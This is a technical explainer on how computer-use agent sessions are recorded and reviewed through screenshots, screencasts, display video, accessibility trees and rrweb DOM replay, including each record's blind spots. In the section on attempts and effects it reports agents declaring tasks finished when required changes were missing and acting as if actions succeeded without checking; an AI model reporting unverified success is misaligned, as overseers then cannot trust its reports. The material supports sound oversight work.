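# Video, DOM replay and accessibility trees as records of computer-use agent sessions

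## What can be recorded when an agent uses a browser or a desktop?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a browser or a desktop by reading the screen or page, clicking and typing. People use these agents for tasks such as filling in forms, updating customer records and making purchases. A session is one run of an agent on a task. Agents make mistakes, and their actions on live websites have real effects, so a person or another model often has to work out afterwards what happened. This reviewer usually relies on only a record of the session.

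A pixel record consists of screenshots or video of what the computer displayed. A structured record describes the page or application itself. In a browser, that description usually comes from one of two trees. The Document Object Model (DOM) is the browser's live tree of the elements and text that make up a page. The accessibility tree is a simplified tree of roles, names and states (a button, its label, whether it is switched on) that browsers and operating systems expose to screen readers and other assistive software. The software that runs the agent can also keep an action log with either kind of record, which is a timestamped list of the commands the agent issued.

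### The agent loop

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes browser agents as working in a loop. The agent observes the current page, chooses an action based on that observation and its goal, and applies the action to the live page. It repeats the loop until it has finished the task, cannot make progress or decides to stop. One observation followed by one action makes a step. The page keeps running while the model computes its choice, so it can change during the interval between observation and action, called the observation-action gap.

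Some agents observe through screenshots alone. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lets Claude models operate a whole desktop this way. The model receives an image of the display and responds with commands such as a left click at pixel (640, 60) of that image. This method works with any program that draws a window.

Other agents read only text. Playwright, an open-source library for automating browsers, offers a server that sends a model accessibility snapshots, so the model needs no vision. In the documentation's to-do list example, the first snapshot contains the heading "todos" and a text box named "What needs to be done?", which has the reference e5. The agent sends a command to type "Buy groceries" into e5 and submit. The next snapshot contains a list with one item, a checkbox, the words "Buy groceries" and a footer reading "1 item left".

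Anthropic's *Browser use tool* lets Claude request either the accessibility tree as text or a screenshot, and click using either an element's reference or a coordinate. Anthropic recommends references where a page has a usable tree, because they still work when the layout shifts. Coordinates are for content that the tree does not describe, such as embedded video, remote-desktop windows and interfaces drawn on a canvas (a rectangle that scripts paint directly).

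Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, a benchmark of 1,302 agent sessions that experts reviewed, write a session as a sequence:

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

Each observation o contains a screenshot, the DOM tree and an accessibility tree. Each a is an action, and each r is the agent's reasoning for that action. The browser applies aᵢ to the page in oᵢ, and the result is oᵢ₊₁. This format is close to ideal for a reviewer because it shows the page before and after every action.

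Current commercial tools do not guarantee that pattern. Claude can return several actions in one response: a click on a search box, then the text "pictures of cats", then a request for a screenshot. The application runs them in order and, according to Anthropic's documentation, can reply to the click and the typing with just "OK". If it does, the saved session holds one image for three commands. It does not show the page when the typing began, although the text went into whatever field the click had put in focus. In its computer-use guide, OpenAI recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write code to control the interface. A single logged call can then contain many actions, with loops and conditions, and the code alone does not show which branch ran.

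The agent's input can also be narrower than the page. By default, the page-reading command in Anthropic's browser tool returns only visible elements down to 15 levels of the tree, and Anthropic tells developers in its documentation to cap the output at 50,000 characters. A log of these inputs is good evidence of what the agent received, but a reviewer needs a recording of the browser itself to find out whether the page carried a warning that never reached the agent.

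### How a browser draws a page, and where each record comes from

A browser turns a page into pixels in stages, and each kind of record captures the output of a different stage. web.dev's *Understand the critical path*, part of a Google course for web developers, lists the main stages.

The browser first fetches HTML, stylesheets, scripts, images and fonts over the network. A network log records the browser's requests and the servers' responses, often in a standard file format called HTTP Archive (HAR).

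The browser builds the DOM from the HTML. It builds a second tree, the CSS Object Model (CSSOM), from the stylesheets to hold the style rules. Scripts can change both trees for as long as the page stays open. A DOM record captures the page at this stage, so it includes elements that style rules hide from the screen but leave in the tree.

Next, during layout, the browser combines the two trees, drops the hidden elements and computes the exact position and size of everything that remains. Grigorik (2014), in *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint*, gives the example of a box half as wide as the window, containing another box half as wide as the first. The source gives both widths as "50%", and layout converts them to pixels, making the inner box a quarter of the window's width. The same stored DOM therefore produces different positions in a window of a different size, so a reviewer also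 needs the original window size to match a click coordinate to an element.

In the last stages the browser paints the pixels, combines overlapping layers and draws the result on the screen. Screenshots and video come from these stages. *Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages* (Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha, 2026) marks two capture points on its diagram of the process, the layout tree after layout and the screenshot after paint.

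Chrome's rendering engine builds the accessibility tree from DOM nodes and layout objects, according to Chromium's *Blink Accessibility*, the developers' description of the code. The engine queues changes to the page and applies them to the tree only when layout is complete, while the graphics processor works on the pixels. Servo, an independent browser engine, follows a similar order but updates the tree during layout, according to its documentation, *Generating accessibility trees for web content*.

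Both trees describe the page, but the accessibility tree includes only some of its elements. According to *The Browser Accessibility Tree*, an explainer from the accessibility consultancy TPGi, an element gets an entry if it may fire an accessibility event or has a property that assistive software needs. Browsers trim much of the rest for speed and simplicity. The tree that Chromium exposes to assistive software omits stray whitespace, wrappers that carry no meaning of their own, and elements hidden by a style rule or an accessibility attribute, but it always keeps the element that has keyboard focus. An accessibility tree cannot convey colours, images or the contents of a canvas unless the page's developer has supplied a text description.

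Browsers repeat these steps. web.dev notes that they often draw a page before its fonts and images have arrived, then rerun all or part of the process as those load. Zhu and colleagues point out that a screenshot of a page with an animation or a rotating banner depends on the instant of capture. Pixels can also change while the DOM stays the same. Harrelson explains in *RenderingNG architecture* that Chrome can scroll a page or animate a visual effect without repeating layout or paint, and that video frames reach the screen by a separate route. Two records of the same second of a session can therefore differ without either being faulty.

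Input travels in the opposite direction. When a click arrives, the browser uses hit testing to decide which element lies at the given point and receives the click. The action log comes from the software that passes the agent's commands to the browser, so it records the point or reference the agent targeted, not the result of the hit test, which happens later.

Native desktop applications have no DOM, so recordings of them usually draw on the pixels of the display, the log of mouse and keyboard commands, and whatever the application exposes through the operating system's accessibility interface.

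### Four questions for a record

A reviewer uses a record to find out what was on the screen, what the agent clicked, what it typed, and what changed as a result. The table shows how much of this a reviewer can learn from each record alone.

| Record | On the screen | Clicked | Typed | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots or video | Directly | By inference, from the pointer or what followed | By inference, from text visible in a field | By inference, from before and after |
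| DOM snapshots and changes | By inference, once a browser redraws them | By inference, from what followed | By inference, from field values if stored | Directly, for the page |
| Accessibility trees | By inference, for text and controls only | By inference, from focus and states | By inference, from the field's value | By inference, from before and after |
| Action log | Not at all | By inference, from the point or reference | Directly, as text sent | Not at all |

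A single recorder can capture data from more than one of these rows. For example, rrweb, the most widely used open-source library for recording the DOM, can also store the browser's click and input events. These events are much better evidence of what received a click than a change in the page is.

The to-do list shows how the records complement each other. The action log contains the text "Buy groceries" and the target e5, and the second accessibility snapshot contains the new item and the count. Together they are strong evidence that the command worked, but if a banner covered half the list, neither would show it. A screenshot would show the banner, but a disabled button in it may look much like an enabled one in a pale colour. *Tactile* (2026), a paper on giving agents better access to application controls, notes that screenshots usually do not encode whether a control is enabled, selected,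 expanded or in focus.

The word "typed" also needs care, because Anthropic's browser tool has a command that sets the value of a form field directly, without keystrokes. A screenshot taken afterwards looks the same as if the agent had typed the text.

Reviewers use several kinds of record together. The six experts who labelled sessions for Lù and colleagues worked mainly from screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, and could check the accessibility trees and the website itself when the screenshots were not enough. The reasoning helps reviewers work out what the agent intended, but it is poor evidence of what happened on the page.

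### Attempts and effects

An action log records the commands an agent issued, but not whether they had the intended effect. For a command to work, the system first has to accept it. *Coati* (2026), which describes an agent for Android phones, stresses that a successful return from the Android interface means only that the operation was accepted. The right element then has to receive the input, the application has to respond, and on a website the server usually has to store the change. *Tactile* lists ways a step can fail: a stale observation, an ambiguous target, an error in converting coordinates, the wrong element in focus, an application that does not respond, or a weak check of the outcome. A log of commands is rarely enough to distinguish these failures.

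The best measurements of this problem come from Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They built 519 pairs of tasks on seven self-hosted websites. Each agent attempted a task once on the normal site and once on a site with a deliberate fault, such as a click that silently failed, a temporary server error, or a "Saved" message for data that never reached the server. They scored each run only on the final data in the site's backend, ignoring the agent's actions and its claim of success. For six agents that read the DOM as text, the faults lowered pass rates by an average of 22.9 percentage points. In 75% of these agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Of the runs on faulty sites that an agent declared finished, 54% to 85% had failed, depending on the agent.

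The researchers planted the faults, so these figures do not measure how often faults occur on ordinary websites. They do suggest that when something fails silently, a list of commands that ends with the agent reporting success is weak evidence that the task succeeded.

In one group of faults in the same study, the server's reply indicates success but the stored data do not change. The six agents failed 70% of the 504 runs that had this kind of fault. These faults are hard to detect in any record made inside the browser, because a network log would contain a success code and a screenshot would accurately show any confirmation message. A recording shows what changed on the page, but it reveals whether the stored data changed only if the session includes a later look at them.

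Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take and assess a screenshot after every step. OpenAI tells developers to check the saved result before reporting success. Both checks improve the run and also add observations to the record that a reviewer can use.

### Two senses of "replay"

Writers on agents use "replay" for two things. The first is viewing a stored session again. *Agentao* (2026), a paper on software for running agents inside other applications, uses the word for an append-only timeline of stored events. DOM replay is also replay in this sense. rrweb stores a snapshot of the DOM and a timed list of later changes, and its player rebuilds the look of the page by applying those changes in sequence. Viewing a session this way sends no new clicks to the live site.

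The second sense is running the actions again. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) proposes a system that records a sequence of actions, summarises it as reusable experience and uses that to guide an agent through a new run. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) executes stored actions more literally. Stored coordinates can point to the wrong thing if the window moves, the resolution changes or the layout is updated. The system therefore keeps a small image of each target, finds the matching region on the current screen and corrects the coordinates before it clicks. When tasks recorded at 1920×1080 pixels were repeated at 1600×900, median token use fell by more than 90% and median execution time by about 60%.

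That is a good result for automation, but a repeated run is a new session. The site may have changed, and repeating a purchase may place a second order. The format of the stored evidence is still useful for reviewing. For every action, Zhao and colleagues keep observations from before and after, screenshots, timing and any error status.

Web archives also replay in the second sense, but they rerun the page's scripts rather than a user's actions. When someone opens an archived page, the browser executes stored copies of the original scripts, which the archive has edited to fetch files from the archive instead of the original server. Zhu and colleagues show that these edits can break a page even when the archive holds every file it needs. A DOM replay avoids this risk because it applies the changes the scripts made during the session instead of rerunning the scripts.

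## How are screenshots and video of a session captured?

The simplest pixel record is the set of screenshots the agent worked from, because the software already produces them and the developer only has to save them. Video needs a separate recorder, which can receive images of a page from the browser as the page changes or copy the whole display at regular intervals.

### One screenshot per step

Anthropic's computer-use tool works on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in memory. The display uses X11, a window system common on Linux. When the model outputs a screenshot request, usually at the end of a group of actions, the application captures the full display. The image shows the state after the last action, and the model receives it before it generates the next action.

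OpenAI's guide to its computer tool also puts the screenshot after the actions. One browser sample in the guide uses Playwright to capture only the page. The desktop sample uses PyAutoGUI, a Python library for controlling the mouse and keyboard, to capture the whole display, which can include the browser's address bar or an operating system dialog that the page capture would miss.

Software usually captures a page in Chrome by sending a command through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which lets outside programs observe and control Chromium browsers. According to Chromium's definition of the protocol, the screenshot command by default returns a PNG, a lossless image, of the viewport, which is the part of the page visible in the window.

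An advantage of these screenshots over a separate video is that they show what the model received, at the same resolution. Small text, such as file names and tab titles, can be illegible in a reduced screenshot, so Anthropic gives Claude a zoom command. A reviewer who has only the reduced image cannot read that text either. Logged coordinates also refer to the reduced image. If the application shrank a 2560×1600 display to 1280×800, a click logged at (640, 400) landed at (1280, 800) on the real display.

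The main weakness is that screenshots can miss what happens between images when the model batches its actions. Anthropic tells developers that if one action in a batch fails, they should skip the rest and return an error for each. The list of requested actions can therefore include some that never ran, so a reviewer has to read the results alongside the requests. OpenAI advises developers to return a screenshot after each short group of actions and to keep the images in memory, so anyone who wants a lasting record has to save them.

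### A screencast of each tab

A CDP screencast fills many of these gaps. The recorder starts the screencast and can set the image format, a maximum size and whether Chrome sends only every nth frame. Chrome then sends the frames one at a time, and the recorder acknowledges each. Every frame includes the page's scroll position and scale, and can include the time when the browser swapped in the new image. According to its source code, Chromium captures these frames from the drawn output of a single page, by default at least 10 milliseconds apart. That allows up to 100 frames a second, but a page that rarely changes produces far fewer.

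Browserbase, a company that sells cloud browsers for agents, has described a recorder of this kind in detail. Browserbase's *Session Recordings* (2026), the announcement, dates the change to January 15. The company had previously used rrweb, and said that the resulting replays were often incomplete or wrong. The new system works as follows:

1. Chrome sends a PNG of a tab whenever the picture changes meaningfully, and each PNG has a timestamp finer than one second. Ten seconds without a change produce no frames.
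2. The recorder immediately streams the PNGs away from the browser to storage.
3. After every ten seconds of session time, the browser sends a message that marks the end of a segment.
4. A separate worker process collects the frames for that segment and encodes them as video in the common H.264 format.
5. The worker corrects the segment's start time, and the player joins the segments together.

Browserbase says it chose PNG over JPEG because JPEG compression loses detail and takes more processor time away from the customer's automation. H.264 normally loses detail too, so any surviving original PNGs are better evidence of small text than the finished video. Encoding in segments also lets many workers run at once. Browserbase says that with enough workers, a six-hour session becomes playable about as quickly as a six-minute one.

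ffmpeg, the open-source program that encodes the video, writes each segment as if it began at zero, so Browserbase corrects the start time by overwriting two timing fields in every file. Each segment covers ten seconds, so segment k, counting from 0, starts 10 × k seconds into the session. In the file's own units, that is 10 × k × T, where T is the number of units per second. Without this correction, an event six minutes into the session would have a timestamp from the first ten seconds.

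Browserbase records up to ten tabs, each as its own video, on one shared timeline. It uses HLS, a standard for streaming video in short pieces. HLS lets a player switch between versions of a video at different quality levels, and Browserbase puts a different tab in place of each quality level. A reviewer can therefore pause at the moment of a click and see what another tab was showing. This is useful when, for example, an agent opens a confirmation page in a new tab and never returns to it.

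Other tools turn the frames into an ordinary video file as the session runs. Playwright's *Screencast* documentation gives defaults of 25 frames a second and a size that fits within 800×800 pixels. At that size, a 1280×720 page shrinks to 800×450, and small text may become unreadable. WebdriverIO's *Session Screencast* describes a recorder that uses CDP frames where it can and otherwise takes repeated screenshots.

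agent-browser's *Video Recording*, the manual for a command-line tool that agents use, explains how such a file keeps time. The tool writes 30 frames a second by default and repeats the latest image until the page redraws, so the video lasts as long as the session did. It also repeats the latest image when a busy machine stalls the encoder. A frozen picture can therefore mean either that the page was still or that the recorder fell behind. The tool reports how many distinct frames Chrome supplied and how many it wrote more than 500 milliseconds late, and reviewers should keep those counts with the video.

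The same tool can produce a contact sheet, a single image made of selected frames. By default, it selects a frame when at least 5% of the pixels change. On a 1280×720 page that is 46,080 pixels, while a 20×20 checkbox covers 400. A contact sheet is therefore a quick way to find large changes, but it can easily miss a ticked consent box.

### A recording of the whole display

Kernel, another company that sells cloud browsers, records everything on the display. According to Kernel's *Introducing Browser Session Replays for Web Agents*, each browser runs in its own small virtual machine and draws its window on an X11 display. When a developer starts a recording, a server inside the machine runs ffmpeg, which reads the display and encodes it as video. The server then sends the video to encrypted storage.

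Recording the display needs no special support from the application, so it also works for desktop programs, but it does need a visible window. Chrome's headless mode, which Chrome for Developers calls a popular choice for automation, runs the browser without a visible interface, so a display recorder has nothing to capture.

Recording video takes processing power from the machine that runs the browser. Kernel's machines had no graphics processors, so Chromium, the video encoder and a live view for human observers competed for the main processor. When Kernel tried a 1080p display, the browsers slowed down, the system load rose sharply and the recordings dropped frames. In response, Kernel fixed the resolution and capped the frame rate. It also locked the display size during recordings, because the live view and ffmpeg read the same display, and if one changed the resolution, the other could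 crash or produce corrupted output.

A heavy recorder can also slow the browser, so pages load later and the agent may act on a more outdated observation. Browserbase's design reduces this risk by encoding the video elsewhere, but it captures only pages. Both companies have a commercial interest in their own method, and neither of their posts includes an accuracy test or a measurement of processor use.

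Display recorders usually sample at a fixed rate. The example in Kernel's *Start a browser session replay recording* sets the rate at 10 frames a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. If a message stays on the screen for d seconds and the recorder takes f frames a second, the chance of catching it is d × f, up to 1. An error message that appears for 40 milliseconds therefore has a 40% chance of being in that recording. A screencast is more likely to catch it, because the change on the screen triggers a frame.

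Developers can also leave gaps in the video on purpose. On Kernel, they start and stop each recording explicitly, and a session can have several recordings. Kernel's launch post suggests stopping the recording before sensitive actions. A reviewer should compare each video's start and end times with the action log before concluding that the videos show everything that happened.

### Cursors, dialogs and menus

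Whether the recorder captures the page or the display largely determines what appears around the page. A screenshot taken at each step can capture either one.

| Item | Image of the page | Image of the display |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse pointer | Only if the recorder draws one | Depends on the capture tool's settings |
| Alert or confirmation dialog | Usually absent | Present while the browser shows it |
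| File chooser | Absent | Present, unless automation software intercepts it |
| Open drop-down menu | Depends on the browser and tool | Present |
| Address bar and tab titles | Absent | Present, unless the browser is full-screen |
| Background tabs | Present if the recorder captures each tab | Absent |

Chrome's page recordings normally lack the pointer, so agent-browser can draw an animated one with a ripple at each click. Playwright can also draw a pointer that moves from one action to the next. The pointer makes the video easier to follow, but both tools draw it from the commands they send, so it adds no independent evidence of where a click landed. It also appears in any screenshots that agent-browser takes during the recording, including those an agent may use.

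According to ffmpeg's manual, display capture includes the mouse pointer by default on Windows but not on macOS. Sabatini (2012), in *[PATCH] doc/indevs*, documented that it is also included by default on X11. Even a recorded pointer may not show where a click landed, because a click that software sends through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) does not move the operating system's pointer. The video may show the pointer in a corner while buttons elsewhere on the page respond.

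The browser draws alerts, confirmations and text prompts outside the page, so a recorder that saves only page images misses them. CDP reports these dialogs as separate events that contain the message, whether the dialog was accepted and any text entered. Saving those events gives better evidence than a picture of the dialog. When automation software intercepts a file chooser, Chrome never shows the dialog, so a display recording misses it too.

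Drop-down menus appear less consistently in screenshots and video. In a Mozilla bug report, a developer opened a menu on a test page in Firefox and took a screenshot, but the list of options was missing. The developer said Chrome handled the same case, at least in automated testing. Browserbase's *Native select support is out!* (2025) describes a similar fault in the company's live view, which had not previously shown these menus when users clicked on them. A reviewer may therefore see a value change from "Standard" to "Express" without seeing the list.

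The missing address bar is more serious, because a page recording of a convincing fake of a bank's website can look identical to a recording of the real one. The recorder should save the page's address with each frame.

### Whether a frame comes before or after the action

A click coordinate can be interpreted only against the page as it was when the click arrived. Suppose an agent clicks a "Place order" button at (500, 400), and the next page has a "Cancel order" button in the same position. A reviewer who matches the click with the frame after it will conclude that the agent cancelled the order.

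The frame before an action usually shows what the agent clicked, and the frame after it usually shows what changed. However, the page may have moved between the agent's screenshot and the click. OpenAI's browser sample checks again that the target is still under the pointer just before it clicks, in case the page has changed since the application approved the action. A screencast helps because it can contain a frame from between the screenshot and the click that the agent never saw. A screenshot taken immediately after a click can also show the old page if the server is still responding.

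Placing frames in order with the agent's actions requires comparable timestamps. Playwright supplies the time when the browser presented each frame, which is better than the time when the recorder received it. For example, the browser might present a frame at 10.00 seconds, the agent click at 10.05, and the frame reach the recorder at 10.12. A recorder that uses arrival times will place that frame after the click, although it shows the page before the click.

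### What pixels establish and what they leave out

Pixels are the most direct evidence of what the browser drew. They include canvas graphics, video and cross-origin frames (pages from other websites embedded in the main one), all of which can be hard to capture in structured records. They also show the combined result of layout and style. *Multimodal models need video. We froze time to give it to them*, from PostHog, which sells session replay, gives the example of a checkout button that turns grey and slides under a cookie banner. A log of DOM changes might record only the new style class. But if the agent read text instead of images, the pixels show what a person would have seen rather than what the agent received.

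An image does not identify the elements in it. Two "Delete" buttons can look the same but act on different records, and a drawing of a button can look like a real one. An image also leaves out state that isn't visible, such as hidden form fields, the characters behind the dots in a password box, or the end of a value too long for its field.

Content outside the viewport is missing as well. If a form has a pre-ticked box below the visible area, the agent can submit the form without the box ever appearing in the recording. Scrolling does not always help, because agent-browser turns off smooth scrolling by default, so the page jumps to its new position and the video never shows the content in between.

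Some actions do not change the screen. When an agent clicks a button that does not respond, a change-driven screencast may produce no frame, and a display recording shows the same picture as before. Only an action log or a record of the browser's input events can show that the agent clicked.

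## How does rrweb rebuild a page from recorded changes, and where does it fail?

DOM replay can show some details that a pixel record misses, such as which of two identical "Delete" buttons an agent clicked and the form fields below the visible part of the page. rrweb captures these by storing the whole page once and then each later change. Sentry, Mixpanel and New Relic use rrweb, according to its project page, and Datadog uses it in its browser recorder. Their products record human visitors to websites, but the same code can run in an agent's browser.

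### The full snapshot

The recorder is a script that runs inside the page. It starts by going through the DOM and writing it out as JSON, a text format for structured data. A plain copy of the HTML would not be enough, for reasons that rrweb's *Serialization* (2018), a design document, sets out. The recorder therefore does several extra things:

- It numbers every node, which means every element, piece of text and comment in the tree. The recorder and the player keep matching lists of these numbers, so a later event can refer to "node 7".
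- It adds information that the HTML lacks, such as the text in a form field.
- It replaces each script with an inert placeholder, so the page's own code does not run during replay.
- It converts relative addresses to absolute ones, because the replay page has a different address from the original.
- It copies the rules out of linked stylesheets where the browser allows this. The replay then keeps its styles even if the originals were on a private network.

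If the page is still loading, rrweb by default starts recording only after the browser's "load" event, which normally comes after the images and stylesheets have arrived. The recording can therefore miss actions an agent takes before then. Developers can reduce this gap by having rrweb start at an earlier event that the browser fires once it has built the DOM from the HTML.

### How rrweb records changes

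After the snapshot, rrweb tracks changes with a mutation observer, a browser feature that notifies a script when elements, attributes or text in the DOM change. *How does Hotjar record your screen?* (Fisher, 2024) first describes a simpler recorder that sends the whole page at regular intervals. A mutation observer improves on this because it responds as soon as the page changes and lets the recorder send only the changes.

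The browser delivers these changes to the observer in batches, after the running piece of script finishes. rrweb stores the net result of each batch. If a script adds an element and removes it within one batch, the recording contains neither step. If a script changes the same text several times, rrweb 2.0.0 keeps only the latest version. A reviewer loses little, because the browser normally delivers a batch before it next draws the page, so the intermediate states never appeared on screen.

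Because of batching, the recorder may also have to record a new node whose neighbour has no number yet. It then writes −1 as the neighbour's number, according to *How does session replay work Part3*, a post by rrweb maintainer yz-yu. The player holds the node back until the neighbour arrives, then puts both in place.

Mutation observers miss typing because the text in a form field can change without changing the DOM tree. BestHub's *Turn Web Interactions into Video* describes the usual solution, in which the recorder listens for input events and intercepts scripts that set a field's value directly. rrweb has separate events for input, scrolling, mouse movements, clicks and viewport resizing. It can also mark whether an input event came directly from the user, which helps with agents because some tools fill in a field through a script instead of sending keystrokes.

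### Rebuilding a page from four events

The invented recording below shows an agent adding a lamp to a shopping basket. Times are in milliseconds. rrweb itself uses numbers for event types and would combine the last two entries into one event.

```
{"time": 0, "event": "full snapshot", "node":
  {"id": 4, "tag": "body", "children": [
    {"id": 5, "tag": "p", "children": [
      {"id": 6, "text": "Basket: 0 items"}]},
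    {"id": 7, "tag": "button", "children": [
      {"id": 8, "text": "Add lamp"}]},
    {"id": 9, "tag": "ul", "children": []}]}}

{"time": 2100, "event": "click", "id": 7}

{"time": 2140, "event": "text change", "id": 6,
  "value": "Basket: 1 item"}

{"time": 2140, "event": "node added", "parentId": 9,
  "nextId": null, "node":
  {"id": 10, "tag": "li", "children": [
    {"id": 11, "text": "Lamp"}]}}
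```

The player rebuilds the page as follows:

1. At 0 milliseconds, it creates a paragraph reading "Basket: 0 items", a button reading "Add lamp" and an empty list.
2. At 2,100 milliseconds, it finds node 7, the button, and shows an animation of a click on it. The basket does not change, because the script behind the button is not there.
3. At 2,140 milliseconds, it replaces the text of node 6 with "Basket: 1 item". It then adds node 10 to the list. The "nextId" value is null, so the new item goes at the end.

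The page now shows one item in the basket and the word "Lamp" in the list. The 40-millisecond gap suggests that the click caused the change, but the recording does not prove it, because a timer or a server message could have changed the page at the same moment.

If the text change in the example were lost, the replay would show "Basket: 0 items" above a list containing a lamp. If the full snapshot were lost, the player would have no node 6 to change. TrueWatch's *Data integrity* describes a similar failure in another company's recorder, where the player cannot apply a change if the snapshot it depends on never reached the server. Events also have to arrive in order, and the last ones before a page closes are the most at risk, according to Amplitude's *Rebuilding session replay’s delivery layer to be lighter on your page*. In an agent's session, those last events may include the click on "Submit".

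Developers can limit the damage by having rrweb take a new full snapshot at intervals. An error in the rebuilt page can persist until the next full snapshot replaces the page. Answering punkpeye in *How does software such as rrweb and OpenReplay work?*, Juice10, a member of rrweb's core team, compared these snapshots to video keyframes.

### Replay in a sandbox

The player rebuilds the page inside an iframe, a page embedded in another page. It applies the browser's sandbox restrictions to that frame to block scripts, form submissions and pop-up windows, so a replayed click cannot place an order. Replacing the script elements would not stop all code from running, because links and element attributes can also contain code, according to *How does session replay work Part4*, a later post in the maintainer's series.

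The player corrects its timer continuously, and yz-yu says changes usually appear no more than one screen frame late. When a reviewer jumps to a later point, the player applies all the earlier changes at once and continues at normal speed from there.

The player simulates some of what the reviewer sees. Many menus open when the mouse hovers over an element, but a script cannot put an element into the browser's "hover" state. The player therefore copies the page's hover rules to a special class and adds that class to an element when the recorded mouse events show the pointer over it. CSS transitions, such as a panel sliding into view, run again in the reviewer's browser. Kernel says rrweb-style tools often miss transitions and other rendering that happens without a DOM change.

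### Gaps that settings can narrow

BrowserStack's *DOM recording*, the documentation for a bug-reporting tool built on rrweb, warns that a replay is unlikely to look exactly like the original and can contain glitches such as duplicate elements. *What is rrweb?* (2025), an introduction to the library, instead promises "perfect visual accuracy". The known failures support BrowserStack's warning, although some come from default settings that a developer can change.

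A recording of DOM changes can miss what a page draws on a canvas. The DOM contains a single canvas element however detailed the drawing is, and scripts can redraw it without changing the DOM. BrowserStack names Google Maps and the design tool Figma as products that can be missing from a recording for this reason. rrweb does not record canvas drawings by default. When a developer turns canvas recording on, rrweb can either intercept the drawing commands so that the player can repeat them or save images of the canvas at a chosen rate.

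WebGL, which pages use for 3D graphics, is harder to record. By default, the browser does not keep the finished drawing available, so a recorder that tries to copy it can get a blank image. OpenReplay's *Canvas and WebGL* tells developers to set the canvas to preserve its drawing, while rrweb 2.0.0 changes this setting itself when it saves canvas images at a fixed rate. The same rrweb release fixed a bug that wiped the backgrounds of WebGL canvases during recording. If the bug affected the live page, the recorder would have altered the screenshots an agent was working from.

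Replaying a canvas is also a security risk, because the player has to allow scripts in the replay frame. According to rrweb, this removes the sandbox's protection against running code, and the setting's name begins with "UNSAFE". A reviewer investigating an agent's visit to a suspicious site has good reason to leave the setting off and use a screenshot of the canvas instead.

Cross-origin frames are missing because browsers do not let a script on one site read a page from another, even when the first page embeds the second. A recorder on a shop's page therefore cannot read a payment company's card form inside a frame. rrweb can include the form only if a second recorder runs inside the frame. UXCam's *Iframe Recording* and Amplitude's *Cross-origin iframes* both describe how the inner recorder sends its events to the outer one, which merges them into a single recording.

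A shop usually cannot add code to a payment company's page. The operator of an agent's browser has more control, because CDP can insert a script into the main page and the frames the browser opens. For agent sessions, whether the recording misses the content of cross-origin frames therefore depends largely on how the operator sets up the recorder. The rrweb recorder in Cloudflare's cloud browsers leaves out this content, according to the company's *Session recording* documentation.

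Images and fonts are often missing from a replay because the recording normally contains only their addresses. The player has to fetch the files during replay, which can fail if the site has deleted them, requires a login or blocks requests from other sites. rrweb can store images and fonts in the recording, but both settings are off by default, and rrweb 2.0.0 marks the image setting as deprecated, although it still works. The image setting also can't capture another site's images unless that site permits it, because rrweb copies an image by drawing it on a canvas, and browsers otherwise block scripts from reading that canvas.

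If a font is missing during replay, the substitute may have wider letters, which can push text onto another line and move the buttons below it. A click coordinate from the action log can then fall on the wrong element in the replay, even though the recording correctly identifies the element that received the click.

### Gaps that come from recording the DOM

Changing rrweb's settings only partly fixes video replay, because the DOM contains the video element but not the frames that the browser draws in it. rrweb can record when playback started, paused or changed speed, a feature substantially reworked in version 2.0.0, but the replay must still load the original file. It can't do so for many streaming sites, which supply video through a temporary address that works only in the original page. Cloudflare says its recordings omit both media content and playback state.

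Shadow DOM lets a page give a component, such as a date picker, its own separate tree of elements. A mutation observer on the main document does not detect changes inside that tree, so the recorder has to find each shadow tree and attach another observer to it. rrweb supports this, but the release notes for version 2.0.0 list fixes for missing children, trees recorded twice and an infinite loop on some pages. A page can also create a "closed" shadow tree, which scripts cannot reach by the normal route, so its contents may still be missing from the recording.

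Scripts can also change a page's styles without changing its DOM, by adding rules directly to the browser's tree of style rules. To record these changes, rrweb has to intercept the commands that add and remove rules. In an older discussion of the code, rrweb's developers acknowledged that the snapshot could miss rules a script had added this way, although the recorder's other observers would catch additions as they happened. Version 2.0.0 added support for stylesheets that a script creates and shares between components.

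A missing style rule can mislead a reviewer more than a blank canvas can, because the replay can still look normal. For example, a page might contain a "Payment failed" message that a style rule hides until it is needed. If the recording lacks that rule, the replay may show the message even though the agent's screen did not.

Recording can also slow down pages that change constantly, such as those with a stock ticker or a script-driven animation. The recorder has to process every DOM change on the same thread that runs the page's scripts, so the page may respond more slowly to the agent. The code discussion also describes a styling library that made rrweb store every style rule again each time the library added one, which caused stylesheets in the replay to grow to more than 45 megabytes. On very large or fast-changing pages, TrueWatch's recorder may repeatedly fail to recover a usable snapshot,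 and it then stops recording the page. rrweb's notes report an 80% performance improvement in one very large benchmark, but the recorder still has to process every batch of changes.

The recorder also runs in the same environment as the page's own code. The release notes for version 2.0.0 describe a fix for older libraries that replace the browser's clock function, which rrweb uses for timestamps. They also describe websites that replace standard functions in ways that could make the snapshot fail. These conflicts were accidental, but they suggest that a hostile page could deliberately interfere with a recorder. A CDP screencast avoids this problem because it needs no code in the page.

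### Can an old recording show today's data?

Browserbase says that a replay watched days later may show current data instead of what the agent saw. Its examples are a weather widget that updates, a clock that moves on and a changed API response (data the page requests from a server). The page's scripts do not run during replay, so whether this can happen depends on what the recording contains.

| Content | What the recording holds | Can it differ later? |
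|---|---|---|
| Text in the page, including times and prices | The text | No |
| Style rules that rrweb could read | The rules | No, but images and fonts they refer to can |
| Stylesheets that rrweb could not read | The address | Yes |
| Images, including charts and map tiles | The address, by default | Yes |
| Video and audio | The address | Yes |
| Embedded page with its own recorder | Its DOM | No, for its text |
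| Embedded page that the player reloads | The address | Yes |

If a page displays a clock as ordinary text, the replay shows the times from the original session. The page's script changed the text every second or minute, rrweb stored each change, and the player repeats those changes and then stops. Text that a script inserted from an API response is also replayed as recorded. If the page showed "£40" during the session, the replay will show "£40" even if the price is now £55.

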